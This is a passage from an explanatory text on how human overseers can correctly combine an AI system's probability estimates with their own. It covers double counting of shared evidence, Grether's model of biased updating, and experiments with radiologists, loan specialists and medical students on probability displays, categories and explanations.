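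The overseer's estimate of 60% and the AI's estimate of 80% correspond to odds of 1.5 and 4. If they rest on independent evidence, the overseer should multiply the odds, which gives 6, or 86%. If the AI has already used everything the overseer saw, the overseer's estimate adds no information and the answer is 80%. An overseer who averages the two estimates gets 70%, which is too low in both cases and leads them to reject an update they should approve.

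A single formula covers both cases:

combined odds = overseer's odds × AI's odds / shared odds.

The *shared odds* are the odds that the prior and the evidence seen by both the overseer and the AI would support on their own. Dividing by them keeps the overseer from counting that prior and evidence twice. The formula assumes that the rest of the evidence is independent.

| Evidence that the overseer and the AI share | What it supports on its own | Combined estimate |
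|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 86% |
| A test log that slightly favours compatibility | 55% | 83% |
| A test log that counts against compatibility | 33% | 92% |
| Everything the overseer saw | 60% | 80% |
| Everything the AI saw | 80% | 60% |

Overlapping evidence can sometimes mean that the overseer should be more confident. If the overseer and the AI both read a log that counts against compatibility and still consider compatibility more likely than not, each must have other evidence that is stronger than their estimate suggests. Multiplying the two estimates would count the log twice, so the right answer is above 86%.

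As with pooling, the answer depends on the prior. If the prior is 90% instead of 50% and the overseer and the AI share no other evidence, the combined estimate is only 40%. An overseer therefore needs to know the AI's prior and what it has read, as well as its final estimate.

### Grether's model and the common errors

In 1980 the economist David Grether proposed a way to measure how far people depart from Bayes' rule. His model raises each part of the rule to a power:

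posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^b × (prior odds)^d.

On a log scale, *b* is the weight a person puts on the new evidence and *d* is the weight on the prior. Both are 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule.

A *b* below 1 is called *conservatism*, or underreaction to evidence. In one example, two bags hold red and blue poker chips, one 70% red and the other 30% red. Someone picks a bag at random and draws eight red chips and four blue ones, putting each chip back. Each red chip multiplies the odds that it is the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue one divides them by 7/3, so the final odds are (7/3)⁴ to 1, a probability of 97%. A person with a *b* of 0.5 would say 84%.

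A *d* below 1 is *base-rate neglect*. Suppose 5% of updates open a security hole, and a scanner flags 90% of those updates and 10% of the others. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises the probability of a hole from 5% to 32%. A person with a *d* of 0.5 would say 67%, and one who ignored the base rate completely would say 90%.

Practice reduces this error but doesn't remove it. *The Effect of On-the-Job Experience on Base-Rate Neglect* compared medical workers, who regularly deal with diagnostic tests, with people in other jobs. Base-rate neglect was common in both groups at every level of experience. But medical workers with more years on the job were less likely to ignore base rates completely, gave more accurate answers, and adjusted their answers more when the base rate changed. Experience made no such difference in the other jobs. Overseers might improve similarly if they learn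 on the job how often flagged updates turn out to be harmless.

Whether people react too much or too little to new evidence depends on the task. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) summarises two bodies of research. Daniel Benjamin's 2019 review of experiments in which people infer a hidden fact, such as which bag a set of chips came from, found mostly underreaction. Surveys of economic and financial forecasts show mostly overreaction.

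*The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024) reports that the same participants, given the same information, underreacted when inferring the underlying state but overreacted when forecasting outcomes. The difference between the two kinds of study is therefore not only due to who took part. An overseer might respond too weakly to an error log when asked whether the update is compatible, and too strongly when asked how many payments will fail next week.

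How much weight people give evidence also depends on its strength. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, start from the idea that people know which way evidence points but are unsure how far to move, so they tend to treat all evidence as moderately strong. Starting from 50%, someone might treat a likelihood ratio of 1.2 as 1.5 and move to 60% instead of 55%, or treat a ratio of 20 as 8 and move to 89% instead of 95%. Augenblick and colleagues found this pattern in abstract and more realistic experiments, in sports betting and in financial markets. No single value of *b* therefore describes a person, because the weight is above 1 for weak evidence and below 1 for strong evidence.

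Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, trace such differences to limits on attention and mental processing, and their model predicts overreaction in complex environments. Much of the work an overseer checks is more complex than the simple experiments with two bags of chips, so the conservatism found in those experiments may not carry over to it.

### Radiologists with an AI's estimates

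The most detailed evidence on how experts combine an AI's probabilities with their own judgement comes from medicine. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists diagnosed past patients from chest X-rays. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 X-rays, which gives a probability for each of several conditions.

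The experiment had a two-by-two design in which radiologists saw a patient's X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used. For each medical condition, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability that the patient had it, and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

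Before starting, the participants read about the AI's past performance, learned that it used only the X-ray, and looked at 50 example patients with its estimates. They also had to answer comprehension questions correctly. Afterwards, only 16% said they thought the AI was inaccurate.

Agarwal and colleagues divided the radiologists among three versions of the experiment:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients once each, 15 in each of the four conditions;
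- 33 read 60 patients four times, once in each condition, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient;
- 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

The repeated readings show how the same radiologist's estimate for the same patient changes when they see the AI's number. The two-week gap was meant to keep radiologists from remembering the AI's earlier estimates. It seems to have worked, since they moved towards the AI's number only in sessions that displayed it.

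To judge accuracy, Agarwal and colleagues had five experienced chest radiologists assess every patient, and counted a condition as present if the average of their probabilities was above 50%. They then scored the AI and each participating radiologist by the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a condition gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the participating radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's and the participants' estimates scored 0.88, so each had information that the other lacked.

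The radiologists did not achieve this gain. Seeing the AI's estimates reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, so they did use them. But their average accuracy did not improve, and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

The effect in individual cases often differed greatly from the average. The AI's estimates made radiologists more accurate when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own, but made those who had been confident that a condition was absent less accurate. Forty-eight percent of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it.

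A person who follows Bayes' rule and understands the AI can't do worse on average by seeing its estimates, because they can always ignore an estimate that adds nothing. The radiologists must therefore have made some mistake in using the estimates.

### Underweighting and double counting

Agarwal and colleagues considered two mistakes that radiologists might make. The first is giving the AI's evidence the wrong weight compared with their own. In Grether's model, with the radiologist's own estimate in place of the prior, *automation neglect* means that *b* is smaller than *d*, and *automation bias* means that *b* is larger. The second is treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both draw on the same X-ray. This second mistake is a general form of the correlation neglect that Enke and Zimmermann found with overlapping computer estimates.

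Giving the AI too little weight wastes information but does no harm on its own, because any change the AI makes to the overseer's decision is still to the right one. Suppose the overseer's estimate is 60%, the correct combined estimate is 86%, and the overseer approves the update only above 75%. An overseer who counts their own evidence in full but underweights the AI's will end up between 60% and 86%. If they stop at 70%, they reject the update, as they would have done without the AI, and if they get past 75%, they correctly approve it.

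Giving the AI's estimate too much weight can lead an overseer to make the wrong decision. If the AI's evidence should move them from 60% to 69% but they count it double, they reach 77% and approve an update they should reject.

Correlation neglect can move an overseer's estimate in the wrong direction even when the AI's estimate is exactly right. Suppose a test log leads the overseer to put the probability that an update is compatible at 70%. The AI has read the same log and has also found a failed test, so its estimate is 60%. Since the AI has seen everything the overseer has, the overseer should drop to 60%. But an overseer who treats the AI's estimate as independent will count it as further support for compatibility, because it is above the prior of 50%. They multiply their odds of 7/3 by 1.5, get 78%, and approve an update they would have correctly rejected without the AI.

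Underweighting the AI's evidence makes this error smaller but can't correct it. If the overseer gives that evidence about a quarter of its proper weight, their estimate still rises from 70% to 72%, and only a negative weight would lower it.

Agarwal and colleagues used the repeated readings to find out which mistakes the radiologists made. They first estimated how far the AI's number should move someone who already held that radiologist's view of the patient. They then calculated how far it should move someone who knew only how common the condition was, which represents a person who ignores the overlap. Finally, they fitted Grether's model with each of the two results, leaving *b* and *d* free, to see which better predicted the radiologists' revised estimates.

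The version that ignores the overlap fitted much better, with a misfit score of 3.25 compared with 29.27 for the version that fully accounts for it. Its weights were 0.26 on the AI's evidence and 0.88 on the radiologist's own. The radiologists therefore seem to have made both mistakes, double-counting shared evidence and underweighting the AI. With these weights, the overseer who starts at 60% and sees an AI estimate of 80% would end up at 67% and reject the update. The correct answer is at least 80%, unless the overseer knows things that undercut the AI's evidence.

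The model also explains why middling AI estimates were the most harmful. If 15% of patients have a condition, an AI estimate of 30% looks like evidence for it, but a radiologist who has already noticed the same shadow on the X-ray may have no reason to raise their own estimate. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, while a correct update would have lowered them.

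Agarwal and colleagues sorted the cases by what would happen to someone who ignored the overlap. In the table, "error" is the average distance from the expert standard, and a negative change is an improvement.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of cases | Observed change in error, in percentage points | Change with correct updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
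| Right direction, too far | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

The observed changes, weighted by how often they occur, almost cancel out, which is why the AI had no effect on average. Underweighting alone would have produced smaller improvements in all three rows, but could not have increased error.

Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. The data therefore don't support another possible explanation, that radiologists revise their estimates only upwards, perhaps for fear of being sued.

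These results have limits. CheXpert dates from 2019 and gives only a probability, whereas an overseer can ask a current AI system to list its evidence and explain its reasoning. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to generative AI. They also did not include the comparison of updating models in the plan they registered before the experiment.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with five experts, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. If the AI detected something that all five missed, its finding would count as an error. The main results still held under several other standards, including one that kept only cases with a clear expert verdict, and when Agarwal and colleagues corrected each radiologist's calibration. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

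### When help from an AI makes things worse

Agarwal and colleagues could not control how much evidence the radiologists had in common with the AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) derives theoretically how the amount of overlap affects the result. In its model, a person and an AI each see some of the clues from a common pool about an unknown quantity, such as the number of payments that an update will delay. The person knows how accurate each source is but treats the two as independent.

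The *precision* of evidence is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so better evidence has higher precision. Let *p* be the precision of the prior, *h* that of the person's evidence and *a* that of the AI's. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. With T = p + h + a, the average squared error of a person who uses the AI and ignores the overlap is

1/T + 2λa/T².

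The term 1/T is what the error would be if the evidence were independent, and the other term is the extra error that overlap causes. The average squared error is 1/(p + h) for the person alone and 1/(p + a) for the AI alone.

The table gives these errors when *p* and *h* are both 1 and the person already has two thirds of the AI's clues.

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, ignoring overlap | Person with AI, allowing for overlap |
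|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.449 | 0.400 |

The weakest AI makes the person's estimates slightly worse, because it adds little new information and makes the person too confident in what they already knew. The AI that is as precise as the person helps them a little. With the strongest AI, the person does better than they would alone but worse than the AI alone. That AI has seen everything the person has, so they would do best to adopt its answer.

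In general, if the person already has less than half of the AI's clues, seeing its estimate always helps. Above one half, it helps only if the AI's precision is greater than

(p + h) × (2λ − 1),

which is about 0.67 in this example. There is also a level of precision above which the AI does better alone, here about 1.1. As the overlap grows, the range between these two levels shrinks, and with *p* and *h* both equal to 1 it disappears when the overlap reaches 75%. Beyond that, a person who ignores the overlap never beats both the AI alone and themselves alone.

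A person who allowed for the overlap would never do worse than either. The harm in the model comes entirely from correlation neglect, so a better AI does not remove it. But the model leaves out automation neglect. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight, which would have made their double counting less harmful than the formula implies. Amin and colleagues also leave measuring overlap in real work to future research, so nobody yet knows whether a typical overseer's overlap with the AI is above or below one half.

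One proposal is to train AI systems to predict what people miss instead of what they already know. An overseer can get some of the same benefit by asking the AI how much its answer depends on evidence the overseer hasn't seen. In the test log example, the AI would report that the failed test has a likelihood ratio of 9/14. Multiplying the overseer's odds of 7/3 by 9/14 gives odds of 1.5, or a probability of 60%, without counting any evidence twice.

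### Recommendations without a number

AI systems often give a verdict instead of a probability. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied how people respond to a recommendation when they don't know the process that generated it (the "DGP", or data-generating process). They showed 377 participants 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person pictured was over 21. An AI then labelled each face "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answers. This produced 60,252 pairs of estimates.

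The AI was right about 76% of the photographs. The participants' first estimates were on the right side of 50% for 62% of the photographs, and their revised estimates for 66%, so the participants would have done better on this measure by copying the AI every time.

Participants hardly changed a confident estimate when the AI agreed with it. They made the largest changes when the AI contradicted a confident estimate, and much smaller ones when they had been unsure. We can compare these revisions with Bayes' rule because the AI's error rates are known. It recommended "over 21" for about 83% of people over 21 and 30% of those under 21, so that recommendation had a likelihood ratio of about 2.8.

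| First estimate that the person is over 21 | AI's recommendation | Average revised estimate | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 32% | 7% |
| About 45% | Over 21 | About 53% | 69% |
| About 55% | Under 21 | About 47% | 23% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 78% | 91% |

By this standard, the participants overreacted when they had been confident and underreacted when they had been unsure. But the last column assumes that the AI's evidence was independent of theirs and that their first estimates were calibrated. Neither is likely, because the AI used the same photograph, and people who were right only 62% of the time probably gave too many estimates near 0% and 100%. It may be sensible for an overconfident person to revise a lot when the AI disagrees.

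Grether's model fits this pattern poorly because multiplying the odds by a fixed factor changes a probability of 2.5% by only a few points and a probability of 45% by many more. People did the opposite. Kovach and colleagues found that two other models predicted the revisions better. In one of them, *weighted inertial updating*, a person finds the nearest probability that agrees with the recommendation and moves part of the way there. If "more likely over 21" means at least 50%, someone at 2.5% who goes halfway will say 26%, and someone already at 80% will stay at 80%.

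This is consistent with the result from radiology, where Grether's model fitted well once it included correlation neglect. The radiologists saw probabilities, from which a person can judge how far to move, while "more likely over 21" gives only a direction. If an overseer is 97% sure that an update is compatible and the AI reports only that it is "probably not compatible", the overseer might drop to just above the 75% threshold whether the AI's evidence is strong or weak.

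About half the participants learned the AI's overall accuracy and saw its success rates for each age group with every recommendation. They revised their estimates in much the same way as participants who didn't get this information.

### Learning how reliable the AI is

An overseer can also learn about an AI's reliability by seeing whether its answers are correct. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested this with 240 people and three tasks of ten questions each. A simulated AI assistant was right 30% of the time when detecting grammatical errors, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. After each question, participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next one right.

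The correct update depends on how firmly a person held their first opinion, which we can express as a number of imaginary past answers, *n*. If they have seen *t* answers including the latest one, their estimate *m* should change by

(outcome − m) / (n + t),

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A person who begins at 60%, as if from nine past answers, should go up by 0.4/10, or four percentage points, after the first correct answer.

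Biswas and colleagues estimated *n* for each person by asking in advance what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. On average, people then changed their beliefs 0.52 times as much as the formula requires, so they were conservative even by a standard based on their own predictions. Errors in estimating *n* may account for some of the shortfall.

Participants also carried their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. Those who ended one task with a 10-point higher opinion of it began the next with an opinion 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as an error because, they argue, a rational person would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, since a system that is good at one thing is often good at others, and participants could not have known that this one's abilities were unrelated. But slow updating makes the carryover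 more harmful, because a mistaken first impression takes longer to correct.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, by Vinas, Blanco and Matute, found that physicians also struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. An overseer who relies on memory may therefore keep trusting an AI's compatibility estimates because it wrote good code last month. A written tally of how often the AI was right about each kind of claim avoids this.

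## Showing probabilities to the overseer

The way an AI system presents its probabilities can reduce an overseer's errors, even when the overseer still combines them. Most experiments on displays and training involve a single probability. The main exceptions are some studies of natural frequencies, in which people weigh several test results or estimate the probability that two events both occur.

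### Counts instead of percentages

*Natural frequencies* are counts taken from one group of cases. Take the scanner from the earlier example. In percentages, 5% of updates open a security hole, and the scanner flags 90% of those and 10% of the others. To find out how likely a flagged update is to have a hole, the overseer has to calculate

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.32.

In natural frequencies, 50 of 1,000 updates open a hole, and the scanner flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the other 950. The calculation becomes

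45 / (45 + 95) = 0.32.

The second version has fewer steps and uses whole numbers. It also protects against base-rate neglect, because the counts already reflect how rare holes are. This works only if all the counts come from the same group. "90 of 100 updates with a hole and 10 of 100 without one" leaves out the base rate, and an overseer who compares those counts will get 90%.

*How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) tested 60 students in Salzburg on 15 problems of this kind. An answer counted as correct only if both the number and the written working followed Bayes' rule. Students answered correctly 16% of the time when the problems used percentages and 46% of the time when they used counts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that 8% of physicians came close to the right answer on a problem about mammograms when it used percentages, compared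 with 46% when it used counts.

Averages over many studies are lower. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, analysed 90 effects from 30 papers. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, report that the full meta-analysis, published in 2017, put the success rate at 4% with percentages and 24% with counts. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that one reason three quarters of people still fail with counts is that many turn them back into percentages before they calculate. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that counts helped mainly those who were already good with numbers.

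Pictures can help further by showing which group is part of which. An *icon array* has one symbol for each case, so an array for the scanner would have 1,000 squares, with the 140 flagged updates shaded and 45 of those in a darker colour. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, adding a tree diagram raised the share of correct answers from 6% to 22% when the problem gave percentages, and from 42% to 60% when it gave counts. But *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, a literature review, reports mixed results for visual aids. McDowell and Jacobs found that counts had a smaller advantage over percentages when both formats came with visual aids.

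Counts also help when people have several pieces of evidence about one claim. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* gave medical students four tasks, some of them with two or three test results. Across all four, 7% of answers were correct when the information was given as percentages and 45% when it was given as counts. The gain was 58 percentage points in the easiest task and about 30 in each of the others. An overseer who has both a scanner's flag and a failed test could expect some benefit from counts too.

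### Counts for a conjunction

The benefit is much less reliable when people need the probability that two things are both true. *How general is the natural frequency effect?* (Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss, 2024) collects earlier results on this kind of question. The table shows the share of correct answers for some of the displays.

| Display | Percentages | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 16% | 22% |
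| Tree diagram | 46% | 50% |
| Double tree, which branches from both events | 16% | 48% |
| Two-by-two table, one study | 96% | 79% |
| Two-by-two table, another study | 78% | 52% |

Stegmüller and colleagues then ran their own experiment with five displays and again found no general advantage for counts. Counts seemed to help with a double tree, while percentages seemed to work better in a two-by-two table.

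The two-by-two table probably does well because it has a cell for each combination of events, so the answer is already there and nobody has to multiply. A display for a longer argument could do the same by showing a shrinking group. With the linked probabilities for the software update, it would read:

- of 1,000 updates like this one, 900 meet their specification;
- 792 of those 900 are also compatible with other programs;
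- 729 of those 792 also open no security hole;
- 692 of those 729 are also easy to reverse.

The last count gives the overseer 69% without any arithmetic. It also shows that each probability depends on the steps before it. The studies that Stegmüller and colleagues discuss have only two events, so they provide no direct evidence about a chain of four. Counts made the conjunction fallacy much rarer in Tversky and Kahneman's health survey, but a person can avoid that fallacy and still give an estimate far from the right number.

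Training, if it worked, would help with any display, but the evidence for it is mixed. Fenwick and colleagues cite studies in which people learned to solve Bayesian problems and kept the skill, with percentages as well as counts. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) conclude in *Calibrated Coarsening* that most training in the wider research shows little effect unless it is as extensive as a statistics course, and that any benefit tends to stay within the subject taught. There is even less evidence that training helps with conjunctions. After Irvine's short probability lesson, which did not state the multiplication rule, most people still averaged the probabilities.

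### Words with fixed meanings

Many organisations express probabilities in words and publish a scale that defines those words. On NATO's scale for intelligence reports, "unlikely" means 10–40%, "even chance" 40–60% and "likely" 60–90%. A shared scale should stop writer and reader from attaching different numbers to the same word, but it works only if the reader remembers and uses it.

In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested this scale with 1,202 people. Participants saw the scale and then an analyst's forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. The forecast gave the probability as a word, a word with its range, or the range alone. They then estimated the probability the analyst had in mind.

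Among people who had seen the full scale, 40% gave an estimate inside the correct range when the forecast used only a word, compared with 69% when it gave the range, with or without the word. When people saw only words, the median estimate was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", partly because more than a third answered within a point of 50%. Numbers therefore helped a great deal, and adding words to them made no difference. Words also have the disadvantage, described earlier, that people tend to count a second verbal forecast as further evidence.

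Almost a third of participants gave an estimate outside the range even though it was in front of them, and their task involved only one probability. If an AI calls each of four independent subclaims "likely", and the overseer correctly reads this as 60–90%, a conclusion that requires all four could have any probability from 13% to 66%. An overseer who has to multiply probabilities needs a single figure for each subclaim.

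### Replacing a probability with a category

Dreyfuss and Hoong propose *calibrated coarsening*, in which the designer shows the reader one of a few categories instead of the AI's probability, and chooses the cut-offs to suit the decision. The simplest version has two categories, such as "above 75%" and "below 75%".

Showing the overseer a category instead of the AI's exact estimate can help if they give the AI's evidence the wrong weight, but not if they follow Bayes' rule, because they then make the best use of the exact number. Suppose compatibility is the only open question about the software update, and the overseer will approve it if their probability that it is compatible is above 75%. The AI has seen everything the overseer has, so the overseer should adopt its estimate, but they only move halfway from their own estimate to the AI's. When they see only a category, they move halfway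 to its average, which is 90% for "above 75%" and 50% for "below 75%".

| Overseer's own estimate | AI's estimate | After seeing the number | After seeing the category | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 80% | 72.5%, reject | 77.5%, approve | Approve |
| 85% | 70% | 77.5%, approve | 67.5%, reject | Reject |
| 65% | 98% | 81.5%, approve | 77.5%, approve | Approve |
| 55% | 98% | 76.5%, approve | 72.5%, reject | Approve |

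In the first row, an estimate of 80% is too weak to move the overseer past the threshold. The category groups it with estimates such as 98%, so it carries more weight, and the overseer makes the right decision. The second row shows the same effect in the other direction. In the third row, the overseer was going to follow the AI anyway and loses nothing. In the last row, the category does harm because it hides the 98% that an overseer with strong doubts needed to see to change their mind.

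Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the designer knew the reader's own estimate, a suitable pair of categories would always work better than the exact number for a biased reader. The proof covers many kinds of bias, including automation neglect and correlation neglect, as long as a higher number from the AI never lowers the reader's estimate. In practice the designer rarely knows what each reader thinks, and the best cut-off is then approximately the probability at which someone who had only the AI's number would change their decision, which is 75% for the overseer. The approximation is good if a small change in the cut-off would hardly affect who follows the advice and the people who follow it are similar to those who don't.

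#### The experiment with loan specialists

To test the idea, Dreyfuss and Hoong recruited 149 American loan officers, underwriters and loan processors with an average of 12 years' experience. Each decided whether to approve real past loan applications, and earned ten cents for each correct decision. About 66% of the applicants had repaid on time. The AI was trained on the records of 300,000 applicants and had access to everything the specialists saw.

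After ten practice cases, each specialist judged ten applications with each of five displays, in random order. One display showed nothing from the AI, and another showed the AI's probability that the applicant would repay. The other three showed only whether the AI's score was above or below a cut-off, which was 30, 50 or 70 depending on the display. Since both kinds of error counted equally, the best cut-off according to the theory was 50.

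| Display | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 68% |
| AI's probability | 70% |
| Above or below 30 | 69% |
| Above or below 50 | 74% |
| Above or below 70 | 67% |

The display with a cut-off of 50 outperformed every other display, and the specialists decided about 7% faster with it than with the exact probability. Showing the exact probability was not significantly better than using no AI. Simplicity can't explain the gain from the cut-off of 50, because the displays with cut-offs of 30 and 70 were just as simple and didn't help.

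The specialists' decisions fit the theory's explanation of why categories work. When they saw the AI's probability, they gave too much weight to their own reading of the application. When they saw only whether the score was above or below 50, they usually followed the AI if their own estimate of the chance of repayment was between about 40% and 90%, and overrode it otherwise.

They would still have done better by copying the AI, which was right 82% of the time. Their own reading added nothing to the AI's score, so overriding it made them less accurate on average. But an overseer who has run a test that the AI hasn't seen may need the exact number to combine with their own evidence. Dreyfuss and Hoong also cite a competing experiment by Agarwal and others (2025), in which online participants checked facts and did no better with categories than with full probabilities. The two studies differ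 in their tasks, their participants and the kind of category they used, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

One cut-off may not suit everyone. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimated from the specialists' past decisions that about 45% would do better with a cut-off of 30 or 70, and that giving each specialist their best cut-off would raise accuracy by another 2.5 percentage points. The 2.5-point figure comes from a statistical model rather than a second experiment.

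Each loan decision involved a single probability, but categories could do harm if an AI applied them to the steps of an argument. All four subclaims about the software update are "above 75%", although their product is 55%. Four independent subclaims with that label could give a conclusion with a probability anywhere from 32% to nearly 100%. The designer should therefore calculate the probability of the conclusion first and put only that into a category. For the update, the overseer would then see "below 75%".

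### Learning to read an AI's confidence

Even a clearly displayed probability can mislead, because AI systems often state too much or too little confidence and few people notice without help. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, with three options for each. After answering, participants saw an AI's suggestion and its stated confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

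Only 29% of the people with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident, and 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Most thought their AI's confidence was about right. The calibrated AI raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for the overconfident one and 6.5 for the underconfident one. People followed too much of the overconfident AI's bad advice and rejected too much of the underconfident AI's good advice.

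In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants how the AI's confidence was wrong and gave them feedback on practice questions. About three quarters now recognised the problem. But they also trusted the AI's answers less and rejected more of its good advice, even though the answers were as accurate as before. The information didn't significantly improve their final accuracy. A warning that an AI is overconfident should therefore include a corrected number, such as "when it states 80%, it is right 70% of the time".

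People can learn the correction for themselves if they get enough feedback. In an experiment for *Learning to Trust* (2026), Li and Steyvers showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its confidence. Participants said whether they thought the AI was right, and found out immediately. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. The table compares participants' accuracy in the first and last ten of 50 rounds.

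| AI's confidence | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant a likely error | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a formula for the accuracy that a person reads into a stated confidence:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence.

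Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly they respond to its confidence. After each round, both change in proportion to how surprising the outcome was. Participants began with a *b* of about 0.6, so they took a stated 50% to mean 65%. To correct for an overconfident AI, people mostly need to lower *b*. When the AI's confidence is reversed, they need a negative *w*, but 44% of the people in that group never learned to reverse it. Their *w* ended near zero, so they ignored the AI's confidence.

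The conditions were very favourable for learning. Feedback came within seconds, and the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that someone who interpreted it perfectly could have scored 97%. Participants also had no evidence of their own to weigh against the AI's confidence. But an overseer may wait weeks to find out whether an update was safe, and small errors in reading probabilities compound over several subclaims. If the correct probabilities for the four software subclaims were each five percentage points lower than the overseer believes, their product would be 43% instead of 55%.

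### Fitting the AI's confidence to the user's

Even a perfectly calibrated AI can be hard to use if its confidence fits badly with the user's. Suppose updates are compatible 80% of the time when the overseer puts the probability at 50% and the AI puts it at 60%, but only 65% of the time when both put it at 70%. If approval requires a 75% chance of compatibility, the overseer should approve the first kind of update and reject the second. But no sensible person would do that, because both estimates are higher for the second kind.

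Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, measure this problem by the size of the largest such reversal, which here is 80% − 65% = 15 percentage points. They tested its effects in a card game with 703 players. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, and said how confident they were. Players then saw the AI's confidence and could revise their answers.

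Three groups had the same AI, but the researchers biased each group's sample of cards differently so that players' confidence fitted the AI's well or badly. Players who started with the wrong guess were at least 15 percentage points more likely to correct it in the groups with a good fit. This comparison isn't perfect, because the groups also saw different evidence.

In a cleaner test, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez kept the badly fitting cards and instead adjusted the AI's confidence to account for what a player was likely to think. They based the adjustment on data from 302 other players. The largest reversal fell from 20 to 12 percentage points, but players made the right choice only about 2 percentage points more often. That is a small improvement for a method that needs a record of users' own estimates, and the game again involved a single probability.

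### Explanations

Khanna, Wang and colleagues found in *AI Transparency Paradox* that explanations led people to give an AI's advice more weight whether it was good or bad. An explanation should help an overseer give good advice more weight and bad advice less. The researchers asked 257 medical students in China to divide 100% among five possible diagnoses for each of 15 patients, before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o, which was right about 73% of the time. Some students saw a single diagnosis and others saw probabilities for several. Half of each group also saw the AI's reasoning.

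When the AI was right, students without an explanation gave the correct diagnosis 87.4% of the time on average, compared with 93.7% for those with one. When the AI was wrong, the averages were 14.3% without an explanation and 9.4% with one. The paper's abstract gives smaller effects (4.3 and 4.6 percentage points) than its main table (6.3 and 4.9), but in the same directions.

The harm was greatest for students who had been right before they saw the AI's wrong advice. They then gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 35.7% without an explanation and 21.3% with one. Showing students the AI's probabilities didn't prevent the harm. Among those who saw them, explanations raised the average probability on the correct diagnosis by 6.0 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.6 points when it was wrong.

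Khanna and colleagues also worked out how accurate the AI would have to be to justify each revision. If a student gives a diagnosis probability *p*, and an AI with accuracy *μ* recommends it, Bayes' rule gives

pμ / (pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/4),

where the 4 spreads the AI's errors evenly over the other diagnoses. With the true accuracy of 73%, a student at 40% should move to 88%. When the AI was right, students with explanations revised as if its accuracy were 88%, which would take the same student to 95%. Without explanations the figure was 84%. When the AI was wrong, it was 79% with explanations and 76% without. The formula treats the AI's evidence as independent of the student's, although both came from the same case, so a correct revision may have been smaller still.

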